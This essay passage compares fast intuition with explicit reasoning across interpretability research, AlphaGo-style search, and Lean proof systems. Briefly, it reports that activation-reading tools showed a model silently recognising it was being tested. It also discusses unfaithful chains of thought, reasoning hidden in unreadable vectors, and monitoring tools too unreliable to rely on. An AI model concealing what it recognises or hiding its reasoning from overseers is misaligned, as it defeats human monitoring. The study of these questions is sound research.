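A model could misreport its arithmetic and still detect other things about itself. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features leads the model to say that it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question is about a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress this default and the model answers. The default stays on when the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

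This is quite similar to the feeling of knowing that game-show contestants rely on when they press the buzzer, and it can go wrong in a similar way. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the features for known names may still suppress the default, and the model then makes something up. Whatever detects familiarity affects what the model says, but that doesn't mean the model can report it.

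To test whether a model can introspect, an experimenter has to know what its internal state is and make sure that the model can't guess it from the conversation. She could do this by planting a concept in the model's activations and asking whether it notices anything. If the model correctly names the concept, which appears nowhere in the text, it must have some access to its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025), Jack Lindsey found evidence of a limited ability to do this. The finding is compatible with the false report about addition, because a model may be able to detect some of its internal states and not others, just as a person may notice that she is hungry without knowing how she recognises faces.

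In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic also described "activation oracles", language models they had trained to answer questions about activations. Such a model receives the activations as a special input, so it is more like a doctor reading her own brain scan than someone noticing a feeling. Its success would therefore not show that models can normally introspect.

### How far researchers can read hidden states

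*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translates activations into ordinary sentences using two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to preserve information. It doesn't have to be true, or even to mean what it seems to mean, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

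Researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had identified the situation as a test without saying so. Other methods supported this. An outside observer can therefore sometimes detect a state that the model's own text does not mention.

Reading a whole network is much harder. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down every layer of a Leela network into features. In one position the best move was an immediate checkmate with the queen, but the network gave it a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defence. The features matched human concepts only roughly. The researchers labelled one "the opponent's queen threatens checkmate". There was such a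 threat in 67% of the cases they checked where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where there was such a threat.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how networks work. In his update, Lindsey says the team now mostly works on research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text have made good progress and already support some of Anthropic's monitoring. He says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, finds it unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures.

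### Hinton's comparison with human intuition

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a Nobel speech that modern AI "excels at modelling human intuition rather than human reasoning". *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) quotes him and likens language models to Kahneman's System 1, because they are fast and fluent, learn from huge numbers of examples, and can't show how they reach their outputs. It describes reasoning as slow, rule-based, self-correcting and able to cope with new situations.

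Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, classifies language models the other way, as System 2 machines, because they produce their answers one token at a time and can reason in writing. He reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one pass or a few, such as a program that labels an email as spam. The disagreement is mostly about whether to consider a single pass, which is fast and has hidden steps, or a long chain of thought, which is slow and has steps that anyone can read, though they don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues also say they use the two systems only as a metaphor.

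Hinton's comparison therefore fits a single forward pass better than a whole language model. Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP was new, and Lean could check every step, so it would be odd to say in 2026 that such models use intuition but don't reason.

The contrast with reasoning is too sharp even for a single pass. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had combined two facts in one pass, which looks like a short piece of reasoning with its middle step hidden. Hinton could accept this if human intuition also contains such steps, but then the phrase "rather than human reasoning" is misleading.

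### What follows for people

The chess networks choose strong moves in positions they have never encountered, and they have no means of giving a reason. Hidden computation can therefore produce skilled judgements without stated reasons, and a defender of the separate-faculty view can no longer argue that it cannot.

She might reply that the networks' insight came from people, as Avraham argued about programs that find straight lines. This objection is weak in Leela's case, because Leela learned mainly from games that earlier versions of the program had played against themselves. Its designers did build in knowledge of which squares each kind of piece can reach, but a beginner learns this in one lesson.

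Human intuition may not work in the same way. A pupil and Claude can both answer 95, but the pupil may really have carried the 1. Similarly, a grandmaster and a network can choose the same move for different reasons. Researchers found Leela's look-ahead by changing single numbers in the middle of a pass and running it again, which nobody can do with a grandmaster's brain. Researchers can use the networks to decide what to look for in people, such as a preferred move that a cautious habit overrides at the last moment, but evidence that people do this would have to come from studying people.

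None of this shows that the networks are conscious. When Leela gives a move a probability of 36%, that is a judgement in the sense that it is right or wrong, but it gives no reason to think that the move seems good to anything. A language model may write that an argument feels right to it, but it learned to write from people who say such things. Accurate reports of planted states are better evidence that a model has access to its own internal states, because it can't have copied them from the conversation. They still leave open whether the model experiences anything, which it would have to do to have seemings in George Bealer's sense, since he defines them as conscious.

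## Combining fast recognition with explicit reasoning in general AI

Leela's network chose strong chess moves in a single pass, but it played far better when a program used it to search ahead. Researchers who hope to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) must similarly decide, in every field, how much to leave to fast recognition, how much to work out step by step, and how to connect the two.

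### A network that guides search

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two neural networks to greatly reduce the search. A policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability, so the program could concentrate on a few moves. A value network estimated who would win, so the program didn't have to play every line to the end.

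The program runs many simulations before each move. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves the program has already tried until it reaches a new position. The networks assess that position, and the program uses the result to update the average for every move on the way there. At each point in a simulation, the program chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

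- Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this move.
- P is the probability the policy network gave the move at first sight.
- n is the number of simulations that have gone through this move.
- N is the number that have gone through any move from this position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

This version of the rule comes from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. The bonus after Q is large for moves that the network likes and the program has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows. Suppose that c is 1 and N is 100:

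| | P | Q | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.574 |
| Move B | 0.1 | 0.55 | 20 | 0.55 + 0.1 × 10/21 = 0.598 |

The network's first impression strongly favoured A, but B has done better in the simulations, so the next simulation goes to B. The program would still play A if the search stopped now, because it plays the move with the most simulations and A leads by 80 to 20. If the averages stayed the same and we ignored other moves, B would catch up when N reached about 400, and the program would then play B. The search can therefore override a first impression, but only if it has enough time.

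The search can miss a brilliant move if the network gives it a very low probability. An untried move starts with Q = 0, so with a probability of 0.001 its score wouldn't reach 0.55 until N was about 300,000. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training. Its designers reduced the risk of missing such moves in training by mixing random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that the program might try any move.

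One of AlphaGo's policy networks learned to predict the moves of human experts and was right 57% of the time. Further training through self-play produced a network that beat it in more than 80% of games when neither used search. But AlphaGo performed better with the weaker network guiding its search. Silver, Huang and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves.

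With search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. This took a lot of computing power. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, 1,500 times as long as a simpler pattern-matching program that predicted the expert's move only 24% of the time.

### Training a network on the results of search

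If search improves on a network's first impressions, the network can also learn from the results. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call this expert iteration and compare it to the way people learn a game. In their account, good intuitions (System 1) pick out lines worth analysing, and repeated analysis (System 2) gradually improves the intuitions. Their method repeats four steps:

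1. The network plays against itself to produce a variety of positions.
2. In each position, a search guided by the network works out which moves are best.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict the results of the search in a single pass.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

They tested the parts of this method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They trained a network on searches that each ran 10,000 simulations. Without searching, the network won 87 of 162 games against the program that had carried out those searches. When the network guided a search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Using the network halved the speed of the search, but this mattered little, because doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

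The training target also mattered. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the move the search chose and another to predict how the search divided its simulations among the moves. Both failed to predict the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the second network played better. Its training penalized it less for confusing two moves of nearly equal strength, and so focused on the decisions that mattered more.

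AlphaGo Zero used the same approach without any human games. Its single network takes a position and gives a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, along with a penalty for large weights:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game, π is the share of simulations the search gave to each move, and the sum covers all the moves. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1, but the search gives A 30% of its simulations and B 70%. The second part of the formula is then about 1.77. It would fall to about 0.61 if the network's probabilities changed to 0.3 and 0.7. Training the network to reduce this term therefore builds the result of one search into the network's initial probabilities for the next.

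Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared versions of the program, giving each five seconds per move. On their rating scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015, with search | 3,144 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, with search | 3,739 |
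| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

The new network could nearly match in one pass what the 2015 program needed search to do. Michael Redmond's "half-memory" may have developed similarly, from positions he once had to work out. Even with the new network's better intuition, search still added 2,130 points.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go very differently from a person. It played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. It learned about ladders late in its training, though human beginners learn this type of capture early. It also came to prefer some corner sequences that no professional had known. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls being taught as a student that computers could never do anything new because they were deterministic machines. AlphaGo Zero used randomness to explore, but a deterministic rule for generating random-looking numbers would have worked just as well.

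The method works in Go because the program has the exact rules, so it can simulate future moves correctly, and because every game ends with a clear winner. A nurse can't simulate an infant's next day 1,600 times to find out which treatment works best.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Language models can use explicit reasoning in fields without exact rules, because they write their intermediate steps in ordinary language. To train a reasoning model, developers usually give it problems with known answers and let it write many attempts at each. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of steps in the successful attempts more likely. The model may learn to divide a problem into parts, check a result or go back and try another approach, even if nobody has shown it when to do so.

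*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent progress in informal mathematics, where proofs are in ordinary language, largely to longer chains of thought and to agents, which also use tools. But when only the final answer is marked, an attempt with a wrong step and a lucky result gets the same reward as a sound one. This may be one reason chains of thought aren't always faithful.

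Researchers can use chess to compare written reasoning with search by an outside program. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion weights on text records of games. The model could estimate the value of each move and write down the resulting position. In one arrangement, an outside program ran a search similar to AlphaGo's and called the model at each step. In the other, the model wrote out a whole search as text, including the moves, the replies and their values, before choosing a move.

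In one position the model at first gave the highest value to a move to the square d6. After it had written out the replies to its three best candidates, it switched to a capture on g6, which was the only winning move. It also played better when it wrote longer searches. The outside search gave these results:

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
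| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The ratings with search are rough, because they are on a scale for fast games and the model with search was too slow to play at that speed. Still, search probably raised the rating much less than it did for AlphaGo Zero, with each extra simulation adding less than the one before.

The model that wrote out its searches was the original network after some further training on examples of search, so one network can learn both to form a first impression and to search explicitly. However, its training examples, which were search trees with values from Stockfish, were about the best available. Schultz and colleagues say that how to design good value functions for general conversation, where nothing like Stockfish exists, remains an open question.

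### Proposers and exact checkers

Mathematics has no equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish for evaluating a partial proof, but it does have an exact test for a finished one. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* contrasts systems that write informal proofs, which experts have to check, with systems that write formal proofs in a language such as Lean. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its Lean system AlphaProof and a geometry program had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

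h1, the system built by Moalla and colleagues, shows how simple such a design can be:

1. A language model receives a mathematical statement in Lean, with the proof missing.
2. It edits the proof. After every edit, Lean lists the errors and what remains to be proved. The model can also search a library of known theorems or test a fragment.
3. When the model submits the proof, a separate program checks it against the original statement and rejects unfinished steps and added assumptions.
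4. If the proof fails, a language model summarises the progress and the failed approaches, and the work continues from there until a proof passes or the money runs out.

With one run per problem, h1 solved 670 of 672 problems from past Putnam undergraduate competitions and all six from the 2026 Olympiad. The longest successful attempt took 95 hours of active work, and one needed 1,123 rounds of summarising and trying again.

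Research problems are harder. AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system from Google DeepMind, starts from incomplete Lean proofs, or sketches. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), some agents edit parts of the sketches and use AlphaProof to prove smaller claims within them, while others rate the sketches so that the system can develop the most promising ones. It solved 9 of the 353 open problems it tried from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that two of these had been open for 56 years and that computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

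A success rate of under 3% is quite good here because the checker rejects the failures, though it would be useless for a doctor. If a model's proposals are right 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of including a correct one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Without a checker, a person would have to find a correct one among roughly 297 wrong ones. An exact checker can therefore make an unreliable intuition very useful, as long as it is practical to make enough attempts.

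According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, mathematicians found that even failed attempts helped them understand a problem better, because they could concentrate on the parts Lean listed as unproved.

A checker can also catch mistakes that people miss. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT's draft proof wrongly assumed that a certain function never gave the same output for two different inputs. The mathematicians gave the draft to Aristotle, a program that writes Lean proofs. Aristotle replaced the function with one that worked and completed the proof. The mathematicians discovered the gap only afterwards, and had to translate the Lean proof into ordinary language to find out how Aristotle had fixed it.

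But Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what people meant. h1 easily disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem, because the translator had left out a condition. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with the first Erdős problem that experts recognised as solved by AI on its own. When the proof arrived, the problem's wording was vague and it wasn't clear what Erdős had intended. Someone still has to judge, partly by intuition, whether the formal statement is the right one.

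### Reasoning in internal vectors

Models don't have to put their intermediate steps into words. At the end of each forward pass, a language model normally reduces its last vector, a list of numbers representing its activations, to a single token. Later passes can look up some of the earlier activations, but a result from the last layer gets back to the first layer only through the chosen token. Choosing one of 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of several thousand numbers can hold far more.

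Engineers can avoid this bottleneck by feeding the last vector back in as the next input, or by sending the activations through the same layers several times. A 24-layer model that repeats its layers five times can carry out 120 consecutive steps without extra weights. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes such looped models among its advanced designs.

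The looped model that solved route problems could explore several routes at once. This is an advantage over written reasoning, which usually has to commit to one word after another. But finding routes is a narrow task, and success at it doesn't show that looped models would do better at law or medicine.

The main disadvantage of reasoning in vectors is that nobody can read the steps, so it is hard to find where the reasoning behind a wrong answer failed. Developers can train a model on good written solutions, but they have no similar collection of good reasoning in vector form. Tools that translate activations into sentences may help, but they aren't yet reliable enough to replace a written argument.

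Hidden reasoning matters less if the model has to produce a formal proof at the end. The proof checker Lean checks the proof in the same way whether the idea came from written reasoning, repeated computation on vectors or a mathematician's intuition. A system could therefore justify an answer with a proof that anyone can check, even if nobody can follow how it found the answer. But the proof wouldn't show whether the system had another aim when it chose that answer.

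### When longer thinking is worth its cost

All these designs can use more computation to get better answers, so someone has to decide when they should stop. Roitman estimates that a model typically takes 10 to 70 milliseconds to return a decision in a single pass, while one that writes text takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision.

Longer thinking is worthwhile if its expected benefit is greater than its cost. Suppose a fast model is right 90% of the time and a slow one 98%, and the slow one costs 2 cents more. The slow model prevents a mistake in 8% of cases, so it pays for itself if a mistake costs more than 25 cents (0.02 ÷ 0.08). Filing an advertisement in the wrong email folder would rarely cost that much, but a mistake in almost any medical decision would.

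A system can also use the fast model for every case and pass only the low-confidence ones to a slow model. If the fast model takes 50 milliseconds, the slow one takes 3 seconds, and one case in ten goes to the slow one, the average time is 350 milliseconds. The slow model never receives the cases in which the fast one is confidently wrong, much as people who feel sure of "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem don't stop to check. So the fast model has to be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

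Spending more also brings diminishing returns. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with several language models on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. With the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 50 at a limit of about 30 cents per conjecture and 64 at $4.89, about 16 times as much. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it solved 66 at $25 and 73 at $150. Switching to a stronger model can be a better use of money than raising the limit. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 matched Gemini's 66 for less than $9 per conjecture.

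The same money can also fund one long attempt or several short ones. On five open Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues found that extending a single attempt could be cheaper than starting again. A long attempt can build on earlier results, but it can also get stuck on a bad idea. Fresh attempts solved some problems that a single run had missed.

In mathematics, a system can fairly easily decide when to stop once its proof passes a checker such as Lean. Before that, it can't tell whether it is one step from success or attempting something impossible. In most other fields, it doesn't get a clear signal even when it is right. A model advising someone on whether to change careers could think for a second or a week, and it would have no similar way to check whether it had thought long enough.

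### What each position recommends

The hidden-computation view fits all of these designs equally well, because they are all computations. The other positions in the dispute suggest different ways of building a general AI, but an engineer can use a design without accepting the theory behind it.

In Go and mathematics, AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences and the AI proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against leaving insight to people and using machines only to calculate and check. That plan would make sense if intuition grasped truths directly, without computation. A defender could still recommend it for ethics or art, but would need to explain why intuition would be computable in some fields and not in others.

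People who believe in two types of thinking may want to build AI with a fast network and a separate reasoning system. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, argues that neural networks, including language models, have the characteristics of System 1, while programs that follow explicit symbolic rules have those of System 2. On this view, intelligent behaviour needs both. Riedmiller's example is an AI assistant that adds small numbers correctly but reports that 6 + 58 is 66, as if it had learned only to approximate addition.

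AlphaGo is the best evidence for this recommendation, since its network and search were separate and much stronger together than alone. Other attempts have been less successful. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes a program that combines System 1 intuitions with System 2 reasoning to solve visual puzzles. It solved 83.1% of a simplified set, more than the language model GPT-4, with a tiny fraction of the computation. On the full puzzles, it solved only 10.8% of the training set and 3.0% of the evaluation set, whereas people solve an estimated 85%.

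The proof systems suggest that the reasoner doesn't need to be a separate module. Goedel-Architect, a rival to h1, plans a proof and assigns its parts to different agents. With the same language model, h1 solved 598 Putnam problems in one attempt each, at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect solved 597 with up to four attempts and some help from informal proofs, at $1.47. The one-problem difference is negligible, but it is striking that the elaborate plan brought no advantage. The comparison comes from h1's developers, who had a reason to set up their own system well.

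Even so, h1 combines a network with Lean, a separate module that follows exact rules. How the two are connected also matters, since Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in another simple system but better in h1, which let the models use Lean more efficiently. The results therefore support having a separate checker much more strongly than having a separate faculty of reasoning.

Critics of dual-process theory would expect a single network to do both fast recognition and explicit reasoning, given enough time. Reasoning models and the chess model that wrote out its own search support this, and so does h1, in which one language model generates ideas, tests them and decides what to try next. Running one network for longer is probably the best-supported recommendation for general AI, because the same model can move from algebra to contracts without a new search program for each.

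However, it doesn't prove the critics right about people, because one network could contain two quite different processes, just as one brain could. It also doesn't show that the extra time should be spent on words. If looped models improve, the same recommendation could lead to systems whose reasoning nobody can read.

The Dreyfus brothers thought that expertise comes from long involvement in real situations, not from rules. A designer who agreed with them would give a general AI a body, let it act, and make sure its mistakes had consequences. Van Duijn and colleagues devote part of their book to models that connect vision and language to action, such as those that control robots.

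AlphaGo Zero supports the part of this recommendation about practice with feedback, but not the part about having a body. It learned from millions of games with clear results, and played better than a similar network trained on a large collection of human moves, although that network was better at predicting human moves. AlphaGo Zero practised without a body, as does a language model that improves its proofs in response to Lean's error messages. For board games and mathematics, then, practice with feedback matters a great deal and a body seems unnecessary. A body could easily matter for nursing, cooking or carpentry, where much of the feedback comes through the hands, and success at Go provides no evidence either way.

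Anyone who thinks a judgement should rest on stated reasons will want an AI to give reasons that others can check. The strongest support for this comes from mathematics, where a proof checker lets people use proofs from models they don't understand. A checker also found an error in a draft that mathematicians had accepted. Tests do a similar but less complete job for computer programs, since a program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought of.

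The recommendation is harder to follow where no exact checker exists. A hospital could require its AI to explain why an infant seems ill, but a model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. If the system identifies something definite, such as a change in heart rate, staff can check it. Otherwise, the hospital should treat the warning much as it would an experienced nurse's feeling, and ask how often such warnings have been right with similar infants.
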